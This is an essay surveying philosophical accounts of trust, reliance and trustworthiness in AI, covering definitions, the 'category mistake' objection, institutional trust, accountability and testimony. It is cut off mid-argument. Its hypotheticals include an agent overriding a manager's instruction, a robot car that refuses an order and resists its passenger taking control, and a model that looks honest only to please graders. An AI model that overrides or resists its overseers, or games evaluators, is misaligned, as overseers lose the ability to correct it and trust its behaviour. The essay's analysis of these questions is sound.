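# Trust in AI: what institutional, engineering and social mechanisms can and cannot deliver

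## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean

Researchers in philosophy, computer science, psychology, law and public policy study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They examine when people may reasonably depend on AI systems, and on the companies and public bodies behind them, without checking every result. Institutions have responded with laws and audits, engineers have used tests and mathematical proofs, and the wider public has relied on older tools such as reputation and social norms. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports that the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published by a European Commission expert group in 2019, drew further academic attention to the topic.

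People who debate trust in AI often mean different things by "trust". The most careful definitions come from philosophers, who developed them for trust between people, and most of the disputes are about how far those definitions apply to AI.

### The parts of trust

Trust usually has three parts, as in "A trusts B to do X." *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes this formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin and points out that people rarely trust anyone completely. A patient may trust a doctor to prescribe medicine but have no view about the doctor's skill with cars. Some philosophers think "A trusts B" is more basic, since an infant seems to trust its mother with no particular task in mind. The longer form is more useful for most practical questions because the speaker has to say what the trust is for.

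The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), used a close variant in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Her example of a babysitter shows why C matters. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way, even with kind intentions, because the parents handed over only the care of their child.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when A trusts B to do X, A normally accepts being vulnerable to B, relies on B to be competent at X, and relies on B to be willing to do it. Someone who gives a neighbour a key to water the plants meets all three conditions. The neighbour could let the plants die or search the drawers, and the owner relies on the neighbour to know how to water plants and to take the trouble. Philosophers use the term "therapeutic trust" for edge cases such as parents who lend a teenager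 the car while half expecting trouble, in the hope that this will make the teenager more responsible.

### Reliance, and the test of betrayal

In the philosopher Richard Holton's account, to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will. A person can therefore rely on a train coming on time while doubting that it will. Most philosophers treat trust as one kind of reliance, so they have to explain how it differs from other kinds.

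The usual test for telling trust from mere reliance is whether a person who is let down could fittingly feel betrayed, rather than only disappointed. Someone who oversleeps because an alarm clock broke may be disappointed, even furious, but would be mistaken to feel betrayed. Feeling betrayed would make sense if a friend had promised to ring at six and didn't care to do it. The test depends on whether the feeling would be fitting, not on whether someone has it, because people sometimes react to a machine, such as a car, as if it had betrayed them.

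Philosophers generally credit this test to Baier, although the alarm clock example came later. Her own example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down. People can therefore merely rely on another person, just as they can on a clock.

Baier's own wording is also weaker than the test now named after her. She wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most later writers have dropped "let down", and gives cases that need it. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post, and the defender doesn't. A journal editor agrees a deadline with an author, who misses it. The goalkeeper and the editor have grounds to feel let down, but "betrayal" would be far too strong. It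 would fit if the author had finished the paper and sent it to a rival journal, because that breaks a loyalty the joint work required.

The difference matters in practice because much of the trust that people place in experts, officials and professional strangers involves no loyalty, and a test based only on betrayal would exclude it. The weaker test, which requires only that a failure of trust at least lets someone down, includes these cases and still excludes reliance on an alarm clock.

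### Accounts of the extra factor

Trust may be reliance plus what the philosopher Katherine Hawley called an "extra factor". There are several candidates for what that factor is.

Hardin explains trustworthiness as encapsulated interest, meaning that B is trustworthy when B wants the relationship with A to continue and therefore counts A's interests among B's own. For example, a shopkeeper may take customers' interests into account because he wants them to come back. The account suits dealings between people who know little about each other except what each stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it describes only reliability. An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he enjoys fantasising about them. He serves most of their interests in order to keep them, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

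Baier distinguishes trust from other reliance by goodwill. A trusts B when A depends on B's goodwill towards A, rather than on B's habits, fear or greed. The two can mix. In her example, a customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard the food against poisoners, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. In her later lectures, *Trust* (1991), Baier added that to trust someone is to give that person discretion over how best to look after one's welfare, which is more than counting on a fixed set of actions. Critics reply that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, because people trust strangers without supposing any goodwill in them, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

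Hawley defines trust by commitment rather than motive. In her example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague for lunch, but you don't trust them to provide it, because they never undertook to feed you. In a variation, the two of you enjoy eating together, the colleague talks through tomorrow's menu and you say how much you look forward to it. If that amounts to a commitment, you may reasonably expect an apology on the day there is no food. On this view, you trust someone when you believe they have a commitment and rely on them to meet it, and you distrust them when you believe they have the commitment but decline to rely on them. If there is no commitment, neither word applies, which explains why a patient neither trusts nor distrusts a doctor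 to mend a car.

On risk-assessment views, A trusts B whenever A judges the risk of relying on B to be low, and B is trustworthy if B is willing, for whatever reason, to do what A relies on B to do. The standard objection is that these views erase the difference between trust and reliance. Their defenders could answer that the difference doesn't matter for many purposes, since a traveller choosing a ferry, for example, mainly wants to know whether it will sink. The philosopher Paul Faulkner keeps both notions by distinguishing predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is reliance together with a belief that the other party will do what they are relied on to do. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party ought to be dependable and will be dependable for that reason.

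The choice between these accounts matters for AI because they differ on what a system needs to qualify for trust. Under a risk-assessment view, a good enough track record is sufficient. The other accounts require interests, goodwill or commitments, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have any of them.

### Trust is an attitude, trustworthiness a property

Trust belongs to A and trustworthiness to B. This holds on every account above, and Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature, draw the consequence that either can exist without the other. That leaves four combinations:

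| | B is trustworthy | B is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **A trusts B** | A patient follows the advice of a competent and conscientious doctor. | Patients confided in Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. |
| **A distrusts B** | A listener dismisses an honest and knowledgeable witness out of prejudice about race, gender or class. | Someone stops confiding in a friend who has already given away one secret. |

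The Alemi case also illustrates the difference between two ways trust can be warranted. Her patients may have had decent evidence, since she held a post and presumably behaved as psychiatrists do. If so, their trust was justified in the sense of being rational, but it was still not well-grounded, the Stanford Encyclopedia's term for trust in someone who is trustworthy. Good evidence reduces the risk of misplaced trust but cannot remove it.

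Distinguishing trust from trustworthiness casts doubt on governments' and companies' frequent calls to raise public trust. In *What we don't understand about trust*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament in London, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) objected that more trust is a poor aim. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. According to the transcript, the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". A campaign that made people more confident in every AI product, good or bad, would fail by this standard even if every opinion poll showed more trust.

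In work on AI, the same idea is called calibration. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) argues that users have to calibrate their trust so that they neither distrust a trustworthy system nor trust an untrustworthy one. It adds that building a trustworthy system is not enough to achieve this, because other things also affect how trustworthy users think the system is.

The literature does not distinguish trust from trustworthiness as clearly as the table does. For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) found 241 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that dealt with it in substance. They note that researchers use the word both for an objective attribute of the trusted party and for the trusting party's perception of that attribute. The second usage invites confusion, because a questionnaire that asks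 users how trustworthy a system seems measures their trust and is weak evidence of whether the system deserves it. Here "trustworthiness" always means the attribute itself.

### Whom "trust in AI" is about

The formula A trusts B to do X also shows how much the phrase "trust in AI" leaves open, since it rarely says who or what B is. An invented case will help. A hospital buys an AI drug-interaction checker. When a doctor prescribes a new medicine, the software compares it with everything else the patient takes and warns the pharmacist of dangerous combinations. The pharmacist then decides whether to dispense the medicine or ring the doctor. Suppose that the pharmacists say they trust the checker. At least four trustees could be in play:

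| Trustee | What others count on it for | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| The model inside the checker | Flagging dangerous combinations without burying them in false alarms | It gives no warning about a blood thinner and a new antibiotic that interact. |
| The developer | Testing the product honestly, updating the drug data, reporting known faults | It learns of the missing warning and keeps quiet until the next release. |
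| The hospital that deploys it | Choosing a suitable product, training staff, leaving time to query a warning | It removes the second pharmacist who used to review difficult cases. |
| The regulator | Setting requirements and acting on reports of harm | It receives similar complaints from other hospitals and does not follow them up. |

These need not go together. A pharmacist may find the checker consistently accurate and still think the developer would hide a fault. A patient may know nothing of the checker or its maker and trust the hospital. Conversely, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues observe in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025) that a person can distrust a hospital and trust one physician in it. They would add to the list the individual developers, the training data and the single output that answers a single request. The single output matters because a pharmacist who sees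 a warning on the screen has to decide about that warning, whatever the checker's average record.

*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), which examines research on fairness, accountability and transparency, sorts the objects of trust into technology, organisations and structures. It finds growing interest in using trust in structures to compensate for low trust in organisations' commitment to reducing harm. In the hospital, a pharmacist who doubts the developer's candour would take comfort from the regulator's power to inspect the developer, but would then need some reason to think that the regulator inspects well. Jascha Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, likewise treats AI as embedded in a network of actors, from programmers to platform gatekeepers, and sees governance as a way to bridge the insecurities between them.

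Developers, hospitals and regulators are groups, and philosophers disagree about whether groups can be trusted. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that only things with wills can be trusted, but she used "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) explains that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, chiefly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If she was right, "trust" may be the wrong word for most of the table, not only its first row.

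### The same word in different fields

In computer security, a "trusted" component is one whose failure would break the security of the system around it. The label means that the system depends on the component, and it implies no approval. If the hospital dispenses whatever the checker lets through, with no second review, the checker is a trusted component even if every pharmacist dislikes it. Security engineers usually want fewer trusted components, because each one is another part whose failure would break the system's security.

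Other computer scientists use the word for several measurable properties, such as fairness between groups, protection of personal data, and robustness against inputs designed to cause errors. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues point out that these properties can conflict with each other or with accuracy, since greater robustness may reduce accuracy and fairness between groups may reduce fairness between individuals. Any overall score therefore depends on a judgement about which matters more. They conclude that technical measures capture only part of what trust involves.

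Psychologists treat trust as an attitude of the user, which they typically measure with questionnaires or by watching how often people follow a system's advice. They find that people often trust a system more or less than it warrants. Lipps and Sinthungu (2026) summarise research in which some people over-rely on automated systems (automation bias) and others under-rely on them (algorithm aversion), depending on how they perceive the system's behaviour and how others present it to them. For example, a pharmacist over-relies on prescription-checking software by approving every prescription it passes, and under-relies on it by ignoring its warnings after a single false alarm.

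Sociologists ask what trust does for a society. Niklas Luhmann argued that it reduces complexity, letting people act when they cannot know enough to be sure of the outcome. He distinguished trust in persons from trust in institutions such as law, money or science.

Trust is a policy goal. The European Union's AI Act is meant to create a market in which people will accept AI products, and its drafters treated trust as a condition of that market. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues found that the word "trustworthiness" appears in the Act's binding provisions only in Article 1, which states the purpose, and Article 95, which covers voluntary codes of conduct. The Act does not define the term, although its detailed duties are meant to secure trustworthiness.

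In *The epistemologies of trust*, Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026) at George Washington University attribute the missing definition to four worldviews that people bring to the phrase "trustworthy AI", rather than to an oversight. The technocratic worldview treats trust as a matter of measurement. The relational worldview bases it on agency and a social contract. The Elliott School's notice about the paper, *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), explains this as a dynamic between user and application that can't be found by inspecting the machine alone. The critical worldview sets trust against power, and the pragmatic worldview treats it as what the paper calls "pedestrian verification".

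A technocrat would presumably ask for the error rate of the hospital's checker, while a critic would ask who chose it and who suffers when it is wrong. Even a good answer to one question does not answer the other. *The epistemologies of trust* recommends a framework that keeps all four worldviews and acknowledges the contradictions between them. The paper grew out of discussions among the heads of research institutes at a single university, so it cannot show how common each worldview is or that there are exactly four.

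## Whether an AI system can be trustworthy or only reliable

Some philosophers think no framework could make the phrase "trustworthy AI" meaningful, because only people can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group and worked on its guidelines, called the guiding idea of a trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in 2019. "Machines are not trustworthy", he wrote in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*; "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". He argued that if an unethical corporation or government owned good, robust AI, the quality of the technology would only make its unethical behaviour more effective.

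Metzinger also thought "trustworthy AI" was a marketing story. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, separates that complaint from the objection that the phrase makes no sense. A phrase can make sense and still serve as advertising, so the conceptual objection needs its own argument.

### The argument for a category mistake

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, find much the same argument in several critics. It runs roughly as follows:

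1. Something is trustworthy only if it has an extra factor beyond reliability, such as goodwill, commitment or moral responsibility.
2. AI systems lack any such factor.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

People who accept this argument think it is a category mistake to call software either trustworthy or untrustworthy, just as it would be to give a number a colour. For this conclusion to follow, premise 2 must be that AI systems are incapable of goodwill, not just that they lack it. A doctor who wishes his patients harm is capable of goodwill but lacks it, which makes him untrustworthy. The argument requires AI systems to be like a bathroom scale, which is the wrong sort of thing to have goodwill.

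*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the fullest defence, based on five components of trust: confidence, competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive of goodwill or commitment. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, the car can be good at driving, and the passenger will suffer if it isn't.

Ryan denies that AI can meet the conditions about betrayal and motive. To act from goodwill, a trustee must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, and Ryan thinks a system without feelings cannot be, since nothing matters to it. To honour a commitment, a trustee must understand what the other person expects and be "an appropriate subject of blame" for failing to do it. Ryan thinks it is not appropriate to blame AI.

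AI satisfies the risk-assessment views of trust, but Ryan shares the standard objection that these views describe only reliance. He borrows O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may reasonably disagree about whether to trust that person. The parties to a peace treaty may even trust people who have broken their word before. This is a good reason to think that trust is more than a prediction. It is a weaker reason to deny that AI can be trusted, because two hospitals could also study the same test results for a piece of software and reasonably disagree about whether to depend on it.

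Ryan wants policymakers to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or to drop the phrase. Other philosophers have since extended his proposal to every label that pairs "AI" with a moral word that fits only agents, such as "responsible AI" or "caring AI". They would call the technology reliable, safe or explainable, and would ask people to be "trustworthy about AI". They worry that most of the public will read only a policy's name, and that the name may lead them to credit software with moral qualities. They concede that nobody has tested whether the labels have this effect, so their case depends mostly on how little would be lost by changing the names. Freiman expects "trustworthy AI" to stay in use whatever philosophers recommend.

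### Does trustworthiness require an extra factor?

Ordinary speech only partly supports premise 1. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) reports research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman on how people use words related to trust. The words fell into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Malle and Ullman combined reliability and capability into "performance trust", and sincerity and ethics into "moral trust". People mostly think of performance trust when considering machines, and of both kinds when considering each other.

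People speak of trusting machines without supposing that the machines have any goodwill. A defender of premise 1 can answer that they are speaking loosely, and that someone who "trusts" a bathroom scale is only relying on it. To defeat the premise, a critic needs an account of trustworthiness that applies to machines and still requires more than reliability.

#### Obligations that come from a function

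The philosophers Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. Goodwill may add to trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it. *Beyond the algorithm*, a paper that discusses their account, explains that an AI system can get its functions in two ways. Its design function is whatever its makers intended it to do, while its etiological function comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut well and people kept making them for that reason.

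A system's history matters when its design is bad. Suppose a company builds a cancer-detection program designed to ignore the most common tumours. It works exactly as intended, yet no one would call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp can explain why. Hospitals keep using cancer-detection programs because they find tumours, so this one has an obligation to find them too, and that obligation overrides its design. On their account, a system is more trustworthy the stronger its disposition to meet its obligations, and it counts as trustworthy outright when that disposition is strong enough for the purpose at hand.

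Critics have replied with examples of systems that fulfil their functions very well in ways that harm their users. The main example is recommender systems, the software that chooses the next video or post on a social media site. Companies design recommenders to keep people watching and buying, and continue to use them because they succeed at this, so the design function and the etiological function agree. On Simion and Kelp's account, a recommender that keeps a teenager scrolling until three in the morning by showing her things that make her angry has met all its obligations and is trustworthy. Yet this is the kind of system that made people call for trustworthy AI.

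Simion and Kelp could respond that many designers also intend their recommenders not to divide people politically. But suppose one company designs its system to reduce political division and succeeds only slightly, while another company never tries. The second system would then wrongly count as more trustworthy, because it fulfils all of its functions while the first falls short of one.

One repair is to derive a system's obligations from the standards that *should* govern the role it plays, whatever its makers wanted. Software that helps to diagnose patients takes over part of a doctor's work, and patients need a diagnosis explained to them before they can consent to treatment. The software has an obligation to provide explanations if doctors rely on it so heavily that they no longer understand each case well enough to explain it themselves, but not otherwise. This repair deals with the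 recommender, but only by relying on moral judgements about how people ought to organise medicine or social media. People who disagree about those judgements will also disagree about which systems are trustworthy.

#### Trust without questions

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one form of trust is to stop questioning whether something will do its job. This form doesn't require a view about the other party's motives, so people can trust objects in this way. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists without wondering whether they are real.

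Trusting something without questioning it goes beyond relying on it, since a climber can rely on a rope that she still inspects nervously every few metres. Much everyday use of AI involves this unquestioning trust. A pharmacist who has stopped wondering whether the drug-interaction checker works relates to it differently from a colleague who verifies every result.

But Nguyen describes an attitude of the person who trusts, while premise 1 is about what makes the other party worthy of trust. A climber can trust a rope without question even when it is rotten inside. Nguyen's account could be extended naturally to say that an object is trustworthy when it is safe to stop questioning it. That standard would be demanding, because nobody would be watching for mistakes, but it would still be a standard of reliability, and Ryan could accept it without changing his view.

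#### Two kinds of trust

Zanotti and colleagues start with the purpose of the phrase "trustworthy AI". The European guidelines list seven requirements, and only one of them, technical robustness and safety, covers accuracy and resistance to attack. The others include privacy, transparency, fairness and human oversight. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that the phrase is useful because it covers ethical matters that "reliable" leaves out.

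Their example is software that detects skin cancer. In tests, some programs have matched or outperformed doctors at telling cancerous marks from harmless ones. Some have also performed significantly worse on dark skin, which developers can miss if their test images include too few dark-skinned patients. It may also be impossible to reconstruct how a program reached its answer. A hospital that asked only for average accuracy would not learn about either problem.

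They therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. In both, the trusted party must be reliable, but reliability is not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. Trust in people also requires something like moral obligation or motive, while trust in AI also requires features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They considered using a single notion for both, but thought it would lose what is distinctive about each.

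This definition gives policymakers a workable meaning for "trustworthy AI" without requiring anyone to believe that software has a conscience. Ryan could fairly complain that it settles the argument by definition. He never denied that AI should be fair and transparent, only that these qualities add up to trustworthiness. A shared core of risk and reliability doesn't prove him wrong, since people who depend on a bridge are vulnerable too. Zanotti and colleagues do establish that "reliable AI" is a poor replacement for "trustworthy AI" if people take it to mean only "accurate AI".

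### Do AI systems lack the extra factor?

Premise 2 also has critics. Durán and Pozzi group together several accounts on which AI systems have minimal agency and can hold commitments about what they ought to do. In one of these, as Zanotti and colleagues summarise it, Starke and colleagues agree that a trustworthy party needs some kind of intention, but they define intention weakly enough that an artificial system could have one. A chess program might have an intention in this weak sense, because it gives up a bishop in order to win.

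Whether a weak intention helps make an AI system trustworthy depends on what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability. A weak intention may be enough if the system only needs aims that include the user's interests. It won't be enough if the system needs goodwill, because a system could pursue an aim very skilfully without caring about anyone. Having an aim also doesn't make a system a fitting subject of blame. A chess program that loses has failed at its aim, but it would be silly to blame it for losing.

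Ryan's case for premise 2 is also limited because he wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set more general systems aside as speculative. Many AI agents in 2026 don't fit that description well. They carry out long and varied tasks with little supervision, and they can decline an instruction and give a reason. Some developers also train them on a published statement of values, which might include being honest or refusing to help with fraud. Such a statement may appear to supply the missing commitment.

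The statement is good evidence of what the developer wants. It also works like a promise, in that outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with it and blame the developer for quietly training the model to do something else.

The published statement is much weaker evidence about the model. Training can fail, or it can succeed only in the kinds of situation the developer thought to include. Even if the model behaved exactly as the statement describes, that would not show why. The employer in the objection to Hardin, who treated the women on his staff well for a bad reason, could look just like a fair employer from outside. Likewise, a model might behave honestly because honesty is among its aims, or because training rewarded answers that looked honest to graders, and the published statement would be the same in either case.

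Hawley's account raises a further problem, because a commitment is something that a party takes on. The developer wrote the statement, and the model had no say in it. The model may later produce the sentence "I am committed to honesty", but we would expect that after such training whether or not the model had a commitment. A defender of minimal agency can reply that people also get their values from parents and teachers, and that this doesn't make their commitments fake. That is a fair point about where values come from, but people can also examine the values they were brought up with, and keep or reject them at some personal sacrifice. Whether any current model does something comparable is an open question.

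Published values therefore don't refute premise 2. But given those values and the abilities of recent agents, critics of "trustworthy AI" now have to argue for the premise, which Ryan could largely take for granted in 2020.

### Trusting the institution around the system

One can also keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" without rejecting either premise. The software may lack what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability, but the organisation that uses it might have it. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock argued that earlier accounts face a dilemma. Either only full agents can be trustworthy, which makes talk of trustworthy AI nonsense, or trustworthiness is just reliability. They try to avoid both results by treating AI as a complex system embedded in an institution and applying a model of trust in institutions to it.

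They limit the account to AI that informs decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. A benefits office that uses software to assess claims would be an example. On their account, a trustworthy AI system has three features:

- It is competent at its task. In the benefits office, it would have to tell valid claims from invalid ones.
- It responds to the morally important facts of the situation, such as the fact that a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital.
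- It publicly provides evidence of its competence and its responsiveness, so that claimants don't have to take the office's word for them.

Purves and colleagues use these features to explain why fairness, accountability and transparency appear on so many lists of criteria for trustworthy AI. They complain that the people who write such lists don't explain why a system that meets the criteria would deserve trust. Their account has an advantage here over that of Zanotti and colleagues, who take their list from the guidelines they set out to defend.

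The obvious objection is that Metzinger and Ryan asked whether the software can be trustworthy, while this account is about the benefits office. Ryan had already made this point against Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani, who wanted to extend trust to networks of people and artificial agents. Their example was an eBay auction. Ryan replies that users *trust* the company to protect them from scams, but *rely* on its website and recommendation software. Buechner and Tavani also noted that a passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular member of staff. Ryan uses this example to argue against them that if trust in an organisation is trust in the whole, it doesn't extend to each part, and so it doesn't extend to the software.

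One could answer that trust in a technology is really trust in people. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of public views on an AI tool for use during childbirth, accepts that only moral agents can be trustworthy. It treats everyday talk of a trustworthy technology as an indirect reference to the people and processes behind it. Freiman describes a similar view, on which someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse really trusts the people who built and maintain it.

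Many speakers who call an AI system trustworthy may well mean that the people behind it are, but this can hide the question of whether the system works well. A hospital's staff might be honest and careful but buy a bad checker by mistake. If "the checker is trustworthy" means only that the staff are, the sentence is true and the pharmacist who uses the checker is still in danger. Purves and colleagues avoid this problem by making competence a separate requirement, but their account still depends on the idea that institutions can be trustworthy, which Hawley doubted.

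### Three test cases

Three invented cases show where these accounts disagree.

A drug-interaction checker catches every dangerous combination and suggests replacements when it warns the pharmacist. If several are equally safe, it always lists the one made by the developer's sponsor first, and nobody has told the pharmacists.

A fraudster buys a program that copies a bank employee's voice and telephones customers to ask for their passwords, and it works for the buyer every time.

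A hospital manager tells an AI agent to close every open safety warning before an inspection. The agent closes all but one, and tells the manager that it left that one open because the patient is still taking both of the drugs the warning is about.

| Account | Sponsored checker | Fraud tool | Disobedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan: an extra factor is necessary | Reliable; the developer is untrustworthy | Reliable; the fraudster is untrustworthy | Less reliable at closing warnings, and no moral credit |
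| Simion and Kelp: obligations come from functions | Depends on why hospitals keep such checkers | Trustworthy as a fraud tool | Depends on whether its function is to obey or to protect patients |
| Nguyen: trust is an unquestioning attitude | Pharmacists can trust it, but shouldn't trust its suggestions | The fraudster can trust it | The manager will probably start to question it |
| Zanotti and colleagues: AI has its own kind of trust | Untrustworthy, because it hides the sponsor's influence | Untrustworthy, because it harms people | Trustworthy if people can still oversee and correct it |
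| Starke and colleagues: minimal agency | Untrustworthy if it aims to favour the sponsor | Untrustworthy if it aims to deceive | Perhaps trustworthy, if it acted for the reason it gave |
| Purves and colleagues: the institution | Competent, but provides no public evidence about the sponsor | Outside the account | Depends on how the hospital set up the agent and what it disclosed |

The sponsored checker is the best case for keeping some word besides "reliable". Its warnings are perfect and its suggestions are safe, so it would pass any test of accuracy, but the pharmacists still have good reason to object. Ryan can explain their objection by saying that the developer concealed something from people who were counting on its honesty. Simion and Kelp have more trouble explaining it, because their answer depends on why such checkers stay in use. The checker fails its obligations if hospitals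 keep such checkers because pharmacists value impartial advice, but it may be doing just what it should if they survive because sponsors pay for them. It is strange that a pharmacist would have to study the economics of the industry to find out whether the checker has failed.

Simion and Kelp can soften their verdict on the fraud tool because they distinguish being trustworthy from being a trustworthy thing of some kind. A program might be a trustworthy fraud tool, as a sword might be a trustworthy weapon for a murderer. The fraudster might well call the program trustworthy in this sense, but the victims who mistook the voice on the telephone for their bank wouldn't. An account of trustworthiness therefore has to specify whose trust is at stake, and those people often didn't buy the software.

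The agent that didn't follow its instruction is the hardest case, because people often admire a human being who does the same. Ryan imagines that a friend asks him to keep a secret, and the secret is that the friend has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Telling the police would break the friend's trust but would be right. Ryan thinks that trust in the normative sense requires this freedom to decide whether the entrusted act is moral. He thinks AI lacks that freedom, so he can't credit the agent with using it. On his view, a tool merely failed to follow an instruction, and the failure turned out to be useful.

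Wood points out that a weapon is less reliable at striking if it holds its fire when civilians are near the target, but it may be more ethical for that reason. He concludes that people should not rank systems on a single scale of trustworthiness. The same drone might suit an army at war but be wrong for a peacekeeping force. Similarly, the hospital's agent is a worse tool for a manager who wants a clean screen but a better one for the patient.

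A system can also follow its own judgement with bad results. Tavani describes an imaginary self-driving car driven by a robot, Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to go through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the wheel. Tavani feels let down but thinks it unfair to speak of betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no choice. Ryan treats this as mere disappointment. But on the weaker version of Baier's test, feeling let down is enough for trust if the feeling is fitting, so Tavani's choice of words leaves the matter more open than Ryan allows.

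Johnny-Bot and the hospital agent both put safety ahead of an instruction, and the hospital agent looks better largely because the story gives it a good reason. A real manager could not be sure the reason was good. But the hospital agent told its manager what it had left undone, so she could check the patient's record and overrule it if it was wrong, while Johnny-Bot took that choice away from its passenger. An organisation deciding whether to use such an agent can check whether it discloses what it has left undone and lets people overrule it, without first settling whether it has intentions.

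### Who owes an explanation after a failure

Ryan's main practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy will let companies avoid responsibility for what it does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, because nobody controls their behaviour enough to be fairly held responsible for it. Ryan rejects this conclusion. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car was autonomous. Companies already answer for other products that behave in ways they didn't intend. He also suspects that manufacturers who could blame the software would do so, and would then release it sooner and with less care.

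The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar view in 2018. According to Freiman, she argued that institutions are also complex and autonomous yet are still accountable, often because they keep records of who did what and why. She thinks software companies could do the same.

Defenders of trustworthy AI can agree with nearly all of this. Zanotti and colleagues count accountability among the requirements of trustworthy AI, and Purves and colleagues ask for public evidence. Someone who thinks AI systems have minimal agency might add that the system itself owes something, but this wouldn't cancel what the company owes. If two people share the blame for an accident, neither can escape it by blaming the other. Blaming an AI system would be worse still, because the system cannot pay compensation or lose a licence.

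Giving an explanation is different from owing one. An AI agent may give a useful account of what it did, and its logs may be the best evidence available, but the people harmed also need someone who can say why the system was in use, admit any fault, and change what happens next. With the sponsored checker, the developer owes the pharmacists an explanation for the hidden ranking, and the hospital owes them one for failing to ask how the suggestions worked. With the fraud tool, the fraudster must answer for the calls, and so must anyone who knowingly sold the program for that purpose. With the agent, the developer and the hospital should be able to say when it may depart from an instruction and who decided that. The manager also owes an explanation, because she ordered the agent to close a warning about a patient who was still in danger.

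## What it is to believe an AI system

People who have to answer for what they say give others a reason to believe them. If a colleague tells a pharmacist that two drugs are safe together, she can ask how he knows, and she can go back to him if he turns out to be wrong. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but philosophers disagree about whether she would then be believing the chatbot, as she believes her colleague, or only using it, as she might use a thermometer.

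### Believing a person and believing a statement

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *What Is It to Believe Someone?* (1979) that believing a person is different from believing that what they say is true. In one of her examples, someone says that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo and the listener answers "I believe you". The answer is a joke because the listener already knew this and isn't taking the speaker's word for it.

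A listener can believe a statement because someone made it and still not believe the speaker. Anscombe imagined a listener who thinks that a speaker is trying to deceive him and is also mistaken about the facts. On those assumptions, the speaker will say the opposite of a false belief, so the listener concludes that the statement is true.

Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that someone who tells you something openly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Footprints in a flower bed are evidence that somebody walked there, whatever that person wanted you to think. A neighbour who says "I walked there" gives you her word, and you can complain to her if it was false.

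Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, compares a chatbot with an instrument and a person. You read a thermometer and believe that it is 26°C. You ask a friend who the 39th president of the United States was, he says Jimmy Carter, and you believe him. Then you type the same question into ChatGPT and get the same answer.

To the user, a chatbot is much more like a friend than a thermometer. It takes a question in ordinary words and gives an answer that is true or false, while a thermometer only moves a needle. But when the answer is wrong, the chatbot, unlike a friend, seems no more open to reproach than a thermometer.

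The philosopher Edward Craig called a source like the friend an informant and a source like the thermometer an indicator. An informant tells you something, whereas you infer something from an indicator. The same person can be both. A patient is an informant when she describes her cough to a doctor and an indicator when the doctor listens to the cough itself.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine can never be an informant. Their argument has this structure:

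1. To assert something is to perform an act that one has to answer for.
2. Machines cannot answer for their acts.
3. Therefore, machines cannot assert anything, so they cannot testify.
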